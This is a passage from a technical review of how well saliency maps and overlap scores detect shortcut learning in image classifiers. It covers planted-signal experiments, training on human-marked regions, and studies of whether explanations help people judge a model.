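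*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) gives better support for checking saliency before release. It tested three COVID-19 models that all had an AUC above 0.93 on a public test set but did much worse on hospital data. A clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM maps found that they often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy areas in both lungs that are typical of the disease. The maps came from the public test set, so the models' developers could have noticed this without any outside data. The maps did not show what information the models were using from the bones.

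### Planting signals and measuring the maps

Success stories don't show how often saliency maps miss a shortcut, because researchers write about the shortcuts they found. To estimate how often the maps miss one, researchers have to train models on data with known shortcuts, then examine the maps as if they didn't know about them.

In their 2022 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays to classify bone age, knee X-rays to grade arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection they tied one of three signals to one class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Insertion tests separated the models that relied on the signal (spurious score above 0.85) from the normal ones (below 0.1). They then made saliency maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

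They compared the maps using structural similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The comparisons gave three main measures:

- The **known-signal** measure compares a reliant model's maps, for images that contain the signal, with a mask that gives all the importance to the signal. A high score means that the maps show the shortcut to someone who looks at the right images.
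- The **cause-for-concern** measure compares a reliant model's maps with a normal model's, for images without the signal. A high score means that the reliant model's maps look normal, so they give no cause for concern when they should.
- The **false-alarm** measure compares the two models' maps for images that contain the signal. A second version, "against ground truth", compares the normal model's maps with the mask. High scores mean that the maps suggest reliance on the signal even when there is none.

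In the bone age results below, the last row is for models trained with blurred backgrounds, and the other rows are for the hospital tag.

| Measure | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm against ground truth | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
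| Known signal (blur) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Someone who knew about the tag could see it in the maps. Knowing about the blurred background in advance would not have helped much, because the maps did not show it. The known-signal score for the blur stayed between 0.13 and 0.35 in all three tasks.

The false-alarm scores are more troubling. A normal model ignores the tag, but its maps still resembled a picture of the tag almost as much as the reliant model's did. In the dog task, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the reliant model and 0.76 for the normal one, which should have scored lower. With SmoothGrad on the knee images, the two scores were 0.49 and 0.48. Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal scores but also the highest false-alarm scores, as one might expect, since its maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers.

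A salient tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. A developer can tolerate this because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed shortcut. It requires only one insertion test, which would show that the normal model does not rely on the tag.

### Do unknown signals really go unseen?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency is ineffective when the user doesn't know the signal. Most of the cause-for-concern scores they offer as evidence don't support this. For three of the four methods, the tag scores in all three tasks lie between 0.32 and 0.42, in or just above the range that the group calls weak similarity. By that scale, the reliant model's maps looked different from the normal model's even on images without a tag. Only the guided backpropagation scores, at 0.64 to 0.75, fit the claim that the two models' maps looked much the same.

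However, the developer can't use a difference between two sets of maps as a warning, because they have only one model and no normal version to compare it with. Two normal models trained from different random seeds might also produce maps with a similarity of 0.4, in which case the score would provide no information about the tag. Even a real difference might be only a slightly different emphasis on the same finger bones, which nobody would recognise as a sign of a hospital tag.

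The similarity scale is also unreliable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) applied the same measures to heatmaps of pure noise and got a cause-for-concern score of 0.996, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity below 0.00023 for two images of random noise. The difference probably comes from how the pixel values were scaled. The formula for structural similarity contains small constants that depend on the assumed range of pixel values. If the values in both maps are tiny compared with that range, the constants dominate and the result approaches 1. A score of 0.37 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the setup that produced it.

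The better argument for the group's conclusion is that, in practice, a developer has to look at an image that contains the tag, compute the map for the class tied to it, and realise that the highlighted area is a problem. A study in the same paper, in which 200 people judged models with the help of explanations, also supports the conclusion. The group also tried a program that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept, which might have found the tag without a hint. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

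The overlap check makes the last step easier. If someone has outlined the hand, SC falls whenever the salient pixels lie on a tag beside it, even if nobody has thought about tags. But the sample still has to contain tagged X-rays, and the maps have to explain the right class.

### A classifier trained on heatmaps

Cardozo and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion by replacing the human viewer with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They made heatmaps with integrated gradients, then trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind to tell the two kinds apart. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on heatmaps from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would score 0.5.

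The images came from two collections of computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signals were a small square in one corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole image.

| Signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
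| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

"Unrelated images" lack the signal and belong to classes it was never tied to. On 3dshapes, the classifier used the heatmaps of such images to classify, almost without error, whether the model relied on the signal. The researchers saw nothing in these heatmaps that would have let a person do the same.

This result contradicts the idea that the maps contain no information about unknown signals, but it doesn't give a developer a way to find such a signal. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 models whose reliance on a signal they already knew, then tested it on the same signal. A developer who could produce such a training set would already suspect that signal. It would be more useful to know whether a classifier trained on squares can recognise models that rely on stripes.

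The classifier may also have detected something other than the features that mattered to each prediction. Cardozo and colleagues made "ideal" heatmaps that highlighted only the feature a model used. On unrelated images these scored only 0.49, because both kinds of model use the shape there. The real 3dshapes heatmaps scored far higher, so they must have contained some other trace of how the models were trained. Overlap scores reduce each map to three numbers, which would probably lose such a faint trace.

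### Shortcuts that overlap scores cannot show

Some shortcuts would escape the check even if the saliency method were perfect.

The check can miss a shortcut that is spread over the whole image. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals. One hospital's images are pinker and the other's more purple. They chose 1,000 images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer from the other. A network trained on 800 of them got 99.0% right on the remaining 200, which had the same imbalance. On a test set with equal numbers from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, it got 55.3% right overall and 9.2% in the worst combination. The colour covers both tumour and background, so if the salient pixels lie on the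 tumour, the network may be using the shape of its cells or their colour, and SC would be the same either way. The texture that a scanner leaves in an X-ray raises the same problem.

A shortcut can also lie inside the ground truth region. Delzer and Bender's other medical task was to tell immature ovarian follicles from growing ones. A pathologist should count the layers of cells around the follicle, but in this collection most immature follicles are small and most growing ones are large. The network got 84.5% of the test images right but only 48.1% in its worst group, which suggests that it relied heavily on size. Size is a property of the follicle, so a map that covered the follicle exactly would have an IoU of 1.0 even if the network used this shortcut. The researchers had masked out the surrounding tissue to help the network focus on the follicle. Masking removes background shortcuts,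 but it can't stop the network from using the follicle's size instead of the number of layers.

Finally, the inspected sample may not contain the shortcut. A bone-age model that relies on a hospital tag must use something else when the tag is missing, and its map may then correctly highlight the bones. If one X-ray in 200 has a tag, a random sample of 300 will contain none 22% of the time. The model can also treat a missing tag as evidence against the class that usually has one. Integrated gradients with a black baseline can't show this on an X-ray, because the empty corner is already black.

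### Searching without a suspect

Since 2025, several studies have tried to make the search more automatic, and most still depend on someone knowing roughly what to look for.

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy finds groups of images that share a shortcut. They planted or selected a shortcut in nine versions of five datasets, and obtained usable groups for five of the nine. SpRAy worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. For smiling faces with a watermark more opaque on one class than on the other, only 20% of the 30 images SpRAy put in one of the rare groups belonged there. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew most of the groups by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have done the same.

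Some of their failures are encouraging, though, because SpRAy found patterns the researchers had not intended. In the tissue images, it grouped together a few with a black bar across them, which had all ended up in one class by chance. In photographs of blond and dark-haired people, it grouped images by background colour. The researchers did not test whether the networks relied on either pattern, but a developer would want to see possible shortcuts like these.

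*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) attributes part of SpRAy's difficulty to clustering heatmaps, which works only for shortcuts that are well localised and appear in similar positions, such as a photographer's watermark. Clustering a network's internal scores can avoid this limitation, but a person still has to decide whether an unusual cluster is a fault.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for studying shortcuts that people cannot see. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan, for instance, although clinicians generally can't. OSCAR compares three models: the one under test, one trained on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. For each model, it ranks regions of the scans by average saliency. If the tested model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's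 more than the balanced model's does, the tested model may be using sex as a shortcut. The researchers report that OSCAR's measures rise with the strength of the link between the attribute and the model's target in the training data, and can separate localised shortcuts from diffuse ones. The evidence is correlational, and two models can use the same region for different reasons. OSCAR doesn't need a marked region, but it does need labels for the suspected attribute, so a developer can test for sex, age or hospital but not for an attribute nobody recorded.

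*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that pooling saliency over a dataset assumes the shortcut contributes in the same place in every image. Its method instead groups saliency maps with similar spatial patterns, but it again starts from known attributes.

Other studies test whether an explanation changes as a model relies more on a shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured square to the corner of dog images in a training set, varying the proportion with the square from 0% to 100%. It then added the square to ships and counted how many of the top 10% of salient pixels fell inside it. The share rose as the square became more common in training. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied a planted shortcut in 11 steps and scored concepts instead of pixels. Its scores correlated with the growing gap in accuracy at 0.85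 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. A rival method's scores had a correlation of −0.84 on the faces, so they moved in the wrong direction. These are good tests of a method, but a developer with one model can't use a trend across 11 models to judge whether its score is high. The coloured-square test also depends on knowing the shortcut in advance, since the researchers had to add it to the ships.

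### What a clean result means

If the overlap scores are high in every group and the lowest-scoring images show nothing odd, that is evidence against a visible shortcut that lies outside the marked region and appears regularly in the sample. It provides very little evidence about whether the model relies on a colour cast, the size of a follicle, or a tag absent from the sample.

How much a clean result should reassure the developer depends on how often the check catches shortcuts and how often it raises false alarms. Say 300 of 1,000 models rely on a shortcut, and the check flags 60% of those and 20% of the other 700. Then 680 models pass, and 120 of them still have a shortcut. The risk has fallen from 30% to 18%, which is useful but doesn't rule out a shortcut. If all 300 shortcuts are diffuse and the check flags only 20% of them, the same rate as for sound models, then 800 models pass and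 240 of them have a shortcut, so the risk is still 30%.

These rates are invented, but a developer can roughly estimate the real ones by planting shortcuts in copies of the model. The planted shortcuts should include a diffuse one, such as a colour cast, and one inside the marked region, as well as the obvious sticker, because a check that catches every sticker may still miss the other two kinds.

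## Does good overlap mean the model will work on new data?

Viviano and colleagues' experiments led them to doubt that a model whose saliency falls in the right place will hold up under distribution shift. They had started out assuming it would, as developers who measure overlap before release usually do, because they expect such a model to rely on the lesion or the animal. The lesion or animal will still be there at the next clinic or in the next forest, while a shortcut may not be.

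### Three tasks with a reversed shortcut

They built three tasks in which a shortcut agrees with the label during training and points the wrong way in the test.

The network's first task is to tell whether an artificial image contains one cross or two. In the 500 training images, a small box sits at the bottom right whenever there are two crosses and at the bottom left whenever there is one. The test images swap the corners, so a network that relies on the box gets every image wrong.

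The second task is to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from the PadChest collection and the NIH. In training, 90% of the ill patients came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH, and the test set reversed these shares. The hospitals' images differed in areas far from the lungs, such as the shoulders, so the group used a circle that excludes the image's edges as the ground truth region.

The third task is to recognise pneumonia. The shortcut is the direction of the X-ray beam, which matched the diagnosis for 90% of the ill patients in training and 10% in the test. The regions are boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

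For each task the group trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, in the ordinary way and in five ways that use the regions, with ten random seeds for each. "Right for the right reasons" (RRR), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises gradients outside the region:

loss = classification loss + λ × Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log pₖ)/∂xᵢ)²

Here Aᵢ is 1 for pixels outside the region and 0 inside, pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and λ sets the penalty's strength. GradMask is similar but penalises the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores.

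The other three methods don't use saliency. ActDiff runs the network on each image twice, once unchanged and once with the pixels outside the region shuffled, and penalises any difference in the activations near the output. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell from those activations whether the image had been shuffled, while the main network learns to prevent this. The simplest method trains only on the shuffled images.

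### What happened to overlap and accuracy

The group measured accuracy by AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. A lower score means the network tends to rank healthy patients above ill ones, as it will if it relies on a shortcut whose link to illness has been reversed.

On the artificial images the assumption held, since networks with higher IoU also had higher AUC across all the seeds. Ordinary training produced an AUC of 0 because the network had learned to rely on the box. With ActDiff and the adversarial method, it learned to count crosses instead.

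The X-ray results, all under shift, look different. The IoU figures come from integrated gradients.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
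| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.20, meaning the network ranked a healthy patient above an ill one four times in five. ActDiff raised AUC to 0.68, close to the 0.76 that ordinary training reached when the data had no shortcut, but its IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the joint best IoU but ranked patients no better than chance, so choosing between ActDiff and GradMask by overlap would have meant picking the network that ranked patients less accurately.

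The heart results are weaker evidence against the assumption. ActDiff and GradMask raised both overlap and AUC, although training on shuffled images gave the best AUC with much lower overlap. The correlation between overlap and AUC is about 0.5 for the heart and −0.1 for pneumonia, each calculated from only six averages. Plots of the individual seeds showed no positive relationship on either X-ray task.

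One comparison in the same data supports the assumption. The group repeated ordinary training on X-rays in which the shortcut had no link with the disease. For the heart, AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.70 after training on the skewed data, and IoU was 0.42, compared with 0.33. For pneumonia, AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.20, and IoU was 0.10, compared with 0.05. So the networks trained on clean data had better overlap, though the test images also differed.

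The pneumonia task also provides little evidence about networks with good overlap, because it produced none. Even the network with an AUC of 0.76 had an IoU of 0.10. The task does show that a network's performance under shift can improve a lot while its overlap gets worse.

Viviano and colleagues used small samples and extreme shifts, and all their real data were medical. They therefore ask for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that no relationship exists.

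### Why the two can come apart

A shortcut can lie inside the region, as follicle size does. The direction of the beam changes how both the lungs and the shoulders look, so a network that uses only the pixels inside the pneumonia boxes can still detect the beam's direction. Suppose a region contains a true sign of disease that gives the correct diagnosis 80% of the time, and a shortcut that gives it 95% of the time in training but 5% of the time at a new hospital. A network that uses only the shortcut has perfect overlap on both sets of data, but its accuracy drops from 95% to 5% at the new hospital.

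A shortcut can also have no specific location in the image, like the colour of a stained tissue sample, and a mask can't exclude it. Viviano and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their results.

The saliency map may not reflect what the model relies on. For the same ActDiff networks on pneumonia, IoU was 0.08 with plain gradients, 0.04 with occlusion and 0.02 with integrated gradients, so the score varied fourfold depending on the saliency method.

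Saliency outside the region can be harmless. On the artificial images, the networks trained only on shuffled images could not have learned to use the box, and they performed well when it moved. Their maps still highlighted the box. The group's explanation is that filters learned inside the region also respond to similar shapes elsewhere. Evidence outside the region can also be useful context, such as a clear lung to compare with a cloudy one.

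### Do more accurate networks agree more with people?

If good overlap generally went with good performance, the most accurate networks should agree best with human judgments about where the evidence lies. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tested this on 84 image networks in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. They compared each network's gradient map with human maps from a game in which players uncovered the parts of a photograph they thought would help a partner recognise the object. They measured agreement by rank correlation, scaled so that 100% matches the agreement between two halves of the players.

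DenseNet121 agreed with people most, at 38%, and agreement fell among networks more accurate than it. ConvNeXt, the most accurate of the 84 networks tested, classified 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly but agreed with people at 22%, the same as BagNet33, which classified only 63% correctly. Half of the networks did no better than the average human map, a smudge near the centre that is the same for every photograph.

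The pattern persists in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), which studied hundreds of networks from a public library, including 111 that matched human accuracy on ImageNet. Agreement with human maps peaked at a ResNet-50 trained on images altered to fool it, then dropped steeply as accuracy rose further. Training data and training method helped predict agreement only among the less accurate networks.

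This decline has at least two possible explanations. More accurate networks may have found good evidence that people don't use, in which case low overlap isn't a problem. Or they may be exploiting shortcuts that still work on ImageNet's test photographs because those share the quirks of its training photographs. Fel and colleagues consider the second explanation as likely as the first. The saliency method could also account for part of the decline, since both studies used gradients for every network, and gradient maps may suit some network designs better than others.

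These results mean that a developer who replaces an old network with a more accurate one should expect overlap to fall, and should not treat the fall alone as a warning. They don't measure accuracy under distribution shift, so they can't show whether good overlap means a model will work on new data.

Fel and colleagues also point out that two observers can rely on the same part of a picture but use it differently, a difference that no overlap score measures. They showed 199 people photographs with only some of the important pixels visible and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. A standard vision transformer needed more of the pixels than people did to perform comparably.

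### Training on human judgments

Several studies have trained models to rely on the regions people choose, and many report that this improved the models. These results are the best evidence that a model with good overlap will work on new data, but they more directly support the claim that the training helps. Such training can raise accuracy under shift even if overlap is a poor way to tell which models will do well.

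Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, asked nearly 6,000 people only whether saliency maps were mainly on the right thing. Training encouraged the network to keep a map if two people said yes, and penalised saliency wherever the old map had been high if both said no. In one of the datasets, Waterbirds, the training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, but the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. Across three datasets, the method, CRAYON, outperformed 12 others, including some that need a full outline for each image. On the largest dataset, answers for 10% of the training images were enough.

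In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) replaced most of the human marking with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. An expert writes a short description of each class. The method divides the salient area of each image into clusters, and the vision-language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) labels each cluster as relevant or irrelevant to the class. The network then trains for a while with the irrelevant clusters as the penalised area in RRR.

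The group first tried this on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. As they raised the penalty weight λ, the share of saliency outside the patch and the test accuracy rose together, until the penalty outweighed the classification loss and accuracy collapsed. Viviano and colleagues' artificial task showed the same link between overlap and performance, and its shortcut was also a small object in a known place.

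They then used knee X-rays, where hospital tags appeared on half of the healthy knees in training but on only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. In the test, tags were equally common on both. Accuracy in the worst group, usually the arthritic knees with tags, rose by about 16 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy also rose on skin lesions with coloured patches, and overall accuracy did not fall on either dataset. The evidence on overlap for these medical images is a survey in which 18 people with a data science background preferred the new maps in 86% of cases.

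In one of their side results, only 42% of the clusters that GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, flagged as irrelevant contained any part of a tag, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. Penalising these clusters still raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points, more than half the gain with GPT-4o, even though most of them were in the wrong places.

*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) found a more extreme case in models that answer questions about pictures. The standard model got 40.1% right on a test whose answers were distributed differently from those in training. Training it with a method called HINT to be sensitive to the regions people had marked raised accuracy to 48.2%, and doing the same with irrelevant regions raised it to 48.0%. Random regions also helped, even when the researchers drew new ones on every pass through the data.

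In both cases, the extra demand seems to have helped by stopping the model from fitting misleading training answers so closely. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with the human regions and to 71.2% with the irrelevant ones. On the ordinary version of the dataset, where the training answers are not misleading, accuracy fell by three to four points. A developer who saw only the first result would have wrongly credited the gain to the human regions.

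In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained a vision transformer to attend where people look in photographs, changing only its attention weights. As a control, Knights trained a second copy on the same gaze maps, shuffled so that each was paired with the wrong photograph. The first copy matched human gaze more closely than either the shuffled copy or the original model on all five measures.

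Its accuracy didn't change on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on versions corrupted by noise, fog and compression, or on ObjectNet, a collection that differs from the training data. On ObjectNet the Bayes factor was 89, meaning that the results were 89 times as probable if the two models were equally accurate as if they weren't. Knights presents this as good news, since the model became easier to interpret without losing accuracy, but it also means that better overlap didn't protect the model against distribution shift.

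The experiment is not a demanding test, because training changed the model only a little. It closed about a tenth of the gap between the model and people on one measure of how concentrated attention is. People also don't always look at the part of an image that supports its label. When Knights applied an equivalent procedure to a ResNet-50, agreement with gaze dropped from 0.39 to 0.11 and ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%, so the finding of no harm may not apply to other designs.

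Fel and colleagues achieved the largest gain in overlap by training networks to match the human maps from their game. For a vision transformer, agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. That is encouraging, but the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs.

### Choosing a correction without shifted data

All of these methods have settings, such as λ, that the developer needs some way to choose. Viviano and colleagues chose theirs on validation images in which the shortcut was already reversed. Most developers don't have such images, so the group repeated the experiment with validation data that had the same skew as the training data, and with the penalty strength fixed at 1.

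On the pneumonia task, ActDiff's advantage disappeared. It scored 0.83 on validation but 0.33 on the test, slightly below ordinary training at 0.37. On the heart task, GradMask and training on shuffled images still helped, but developers couldn't have predicted this from the validation scores, which were above 0.9 for every method. The group recommends taking validation data from a different environment. A developer can do this without knowing what the shortcut is, but needs to know that the new environment probably lacks it.

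Delzer and Bender encountered the same problem in their 2026 comparison of five ways to correct a network that has learned a shortcut. Most of the tasks had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the groups that broke the shortcut had eight images in training and two in validation. In the table, the first figure is the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, and the second is the accuracy for the combination with the lowest accuracy.

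| Task | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue, both classes skewed by hospital | 55.3% / 9.2% | 81.3% / 68.7% | 78.7% / 45.9% |
| Cancer in tissue, one class skewed | 75.4% / 42.1% | 75.1% / 54.9% | 75.4% / 36.2% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles | 72.5% / 48.1% | 79.8% / 66.7% | 83.9% / 66.7% |

RR-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the shortcut and penalises sensitivity to it. CFKD alters images until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether each altered image belongs to the new class, and if it doesn't, CFKD adds the image to the training set with its original label. CFKD had the best average in six of nine tasks, but its teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, used in place of an expert who would have had to judge thousands of images.

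The study measured accuracy on shifted data, not saliency overlap with a marked region. Overlap would have been a poor way to detect shortcuts such as tissue colour and follicle size. The successful corrections modified the network's activations or its training images, where such features can be changed.

P-ClArC was more dependable than the two corrections with the best overall results. It removes the shortcut's direction from the activations instead of penalising it, and it raised the average in every task, though usually by less than the other two. On the second tissue task, neither of them raised the average, and CFKD worsened results for the worst group. Choosing settings was also hard, because with two validation images a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right half the time in that group will get both images right one time in four, so a developer who tries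 20 settings will almost certainly find some that look perfect. Delzer and Bender found that, for one correction of the follicle network using shortcut labels from an automatic search, choosing the settings with the best validation score worked about as well as choosing at random.

### When overlap becomes the training target

If a model fails the overlap check, its developer may retrain it on the marked regions. The retrained model will probably pass, but this is much weaker evidence than a pass by a model trained in the ordinary way, because the retraining raised the overlap score directly.

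GradMask's penalty acts on gradients, and its improvement in IoU on the pneumonia task depended on the saliency method. IoU rose from 0.10 to 0.17 with plain gradients and from 0.05 to 0.08 with integrated gradients, but stayed at 0.08 with occlusion, which does not use gradients. A developer who retrained with GradMask and checked the result with plain gradient maps would have seen the largest improvement.

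A network can also satisfy a gradient penalty while keeping the shortcut, because the gradient is close to zero for a feature whose effect has levelled off. If a sticker is already so bright that making it brighter wouldn't change the answer, RRR applies no penalty there, even though painting the sticker out would still change the answer.

In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 models rely on a shortcut, and passing the check lowered the risk from 30% to 18%. If retraining on masks makes 95% of models pass, whether or not they rely on a shortcut, then a model that passes is as likely to rely on one as any other retrained model. Retraining may well have lowered the risk, but the developer has to find that out another way.

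Scoring images that the retraining didn't use helps only a little. It shows that the new saliency pattern carries over to other images from the same source, but the model may still rely on the shortcut. Using a saliency method from another family is better, as the occlusion result suggests, but a model trained to produce good saliency maps under one method will often score somewhat better under others too.

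An insertion test on fresh images is more useful, because it measures how the model's answers change and the penalty didn't optimize for it. The developer should also measure accuracy on images where the shortcut is missing or reversed, if there are enough of them, and still needs to test at other sites. To check whether the improvement depends on which regions were marked, the developer can copy the control from the gaze study and retrain the model with the masks shuffled between images. If that model does as well on the shifted data, the improvement didn't come from relying on the right regions.

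## Do people judge a model's readiness better when they see its saliency?

After testing a model, a person has to weigh the results and decide whether it is ready. Saliency maps might improve that person's judgment, mislead them or make no difference. A good experiment would give people a mix of sound and faulty models, show saliency maps to only half of the people, and count how often each group accepts the sound models and rejects the faulty ones. It needs both counts because someone who rejects every model will catch every faulty one. Few studies come close to this design, and the best-known studies in which saliency maps helped lack most of its features.

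### A dermatologist and a melanoma classifier

Boggust and colleagues spent 30 minutes going through their melanoma classifier with a dermatologist who wanted to know whether it could help with diagnosis. The screen showed each photograph with the lesion outlined in yellow and LIME's salient segments in orange, next to the label, the prediction and the three overlap scores. The researchers showed examples of each overlap pattern, and the dermatologist suggested what to look at next.

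The dermatologist's opinion of the model changed depending on which parts of the photographs were salient. After seeing cancers that the model had recognised from the lesion itself, they said "obviously it does a pretty good job". They were less comfortable when only part of a lesion was salient, because the rest sometimes contained signs of cancer. They then saw photographs in which the salient areas were artifacts or skin near the edge of the image. The dermatologist would have tolerated a few of these, but saw so many that they stopped trusting the model on any photograph and concluded, "I would discard the model."

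MIT News quotes Boggust as saying that the dermatologist reached a confident decision in about half an hour. Nobody tested the decision, but it was probably right, because the artifacts, like the coloured patches that misled Nauta and colleagues' classifier, occurred only in benign photographs. But this was one person judging one model, with the tool's creators in the room. The session doesn't show whether the dermatologist would have accepted a sound model, or whether the maps were necessary, since a dermatologist might reject a model with a balanced accuracy of 0.822 without seeing any maps.

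One of the dermatologist's reactions suggests how a saliency map can mislead an expert. They found it interesting when the skin around a lesion was salient, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented border. They wondered whether the model had detected "really subtle changes that we are not picking up". It may have, but the researchers kept LIME's top five supporting segments for each photograph, so if a small lesion filled only two segments, some of the surrounding skin could be marked salient just to make up the five. A dermatologist who doesn't know LIME's settings can't tell which explanation is right.

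### A researcher and a familiar model

Boggust and colleagues also spent 45 minutes with a researcher who helped develop Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), the method that finds a small group of words sufficient for a prediction. While developing SIS, the team had tried it on networks that predict beer ratings from reviews. In the session, Shared Interest displayed the same networks and word sets for reviews of a beer's appearance, sorted by pattern.

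The researcher had already studied this material by hand, but found the faulty annotations only with the sorted view, and noticed words such as "beautiful" faster with it. They also saw that the model made some wrong predictions because it relied on general praise, and these worried them more than the correct ones.

This is better evidence for sorting than the dermatologist's session, because anyone can confirm an annotation error by reading the review. But it is still one person's experience, again with the tool's authors present, and any second look at the data might have led to some of the same discoveries.

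The researcher's other conclusion is less secure. The researcher assumed that a good model relies on the words people marked, and so took the high SC of most reviews as a sign that SIS picks out meaningful words. A developer who uses Shared Interest to check a model instead assumes that the saliency method is accurate, and takes high SC as a sign that the model is good. It is circular to use the same score for both conclusions.

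SIS partly avoids this problem because it tests the chosen words on the network without using the annotations. Most saliency methods need a separate test, such as the comparison with a randomised copy of the model.

### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They used 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

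The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

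| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly all the students understood the model's fault after seeing the saliency maps. They also became much more certain that snow was the deciding factor. Before seeing the maps, they had all mentioned other possibilities as well.

However, the study had no control group. All the students saw the photographs and answered the same questions twice, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the maps. Some may also have taken the repeated question about trust as a hint that they shouldn't trust the classifier. The students also never judged a sound classifier. If explanations simply make people more suspicious, seven fewer students might have trusted a good classifier too.

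The fault was also unusually easy to see, because snow covers a large part of a photograph, everyone recognises it, and its presence or absence matched the prediction in all ten examples. Even without maps, 12 students named snow and 17 did not trust the classifier.

### Choosing between models and repairing them

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a more demanding experiment with text. They used the classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not be informative in other text. They tested both versions on a new collection of websites about the two subjects.

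| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out newsgroup messages | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on websites | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning judged which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Anyone who relied on results from the held-out messages would choose the wrong one. Each worker saw six messages, with up to six important words highlighted for each classifier. Each method of choosing the messages and words had 100 workers, and most workers chose correctly under every method.

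This experiment improves on the husky study because one classifier really was better, and the researchers measured by how much. However, no group saw the messages without highlighted words. The closest substitute is an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and did not notice its serious problems, but that study used different participants and a different task.

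Choosing the better of two models is also easier than deciding whether one model is good enough, because it requires no standard of what is acceptable. A developer who suspects that a model is relying on a sticker can therefore train a second version on photographs without stickers and ask a colleague to compare saliency maps from the two versions, without saying which is which.

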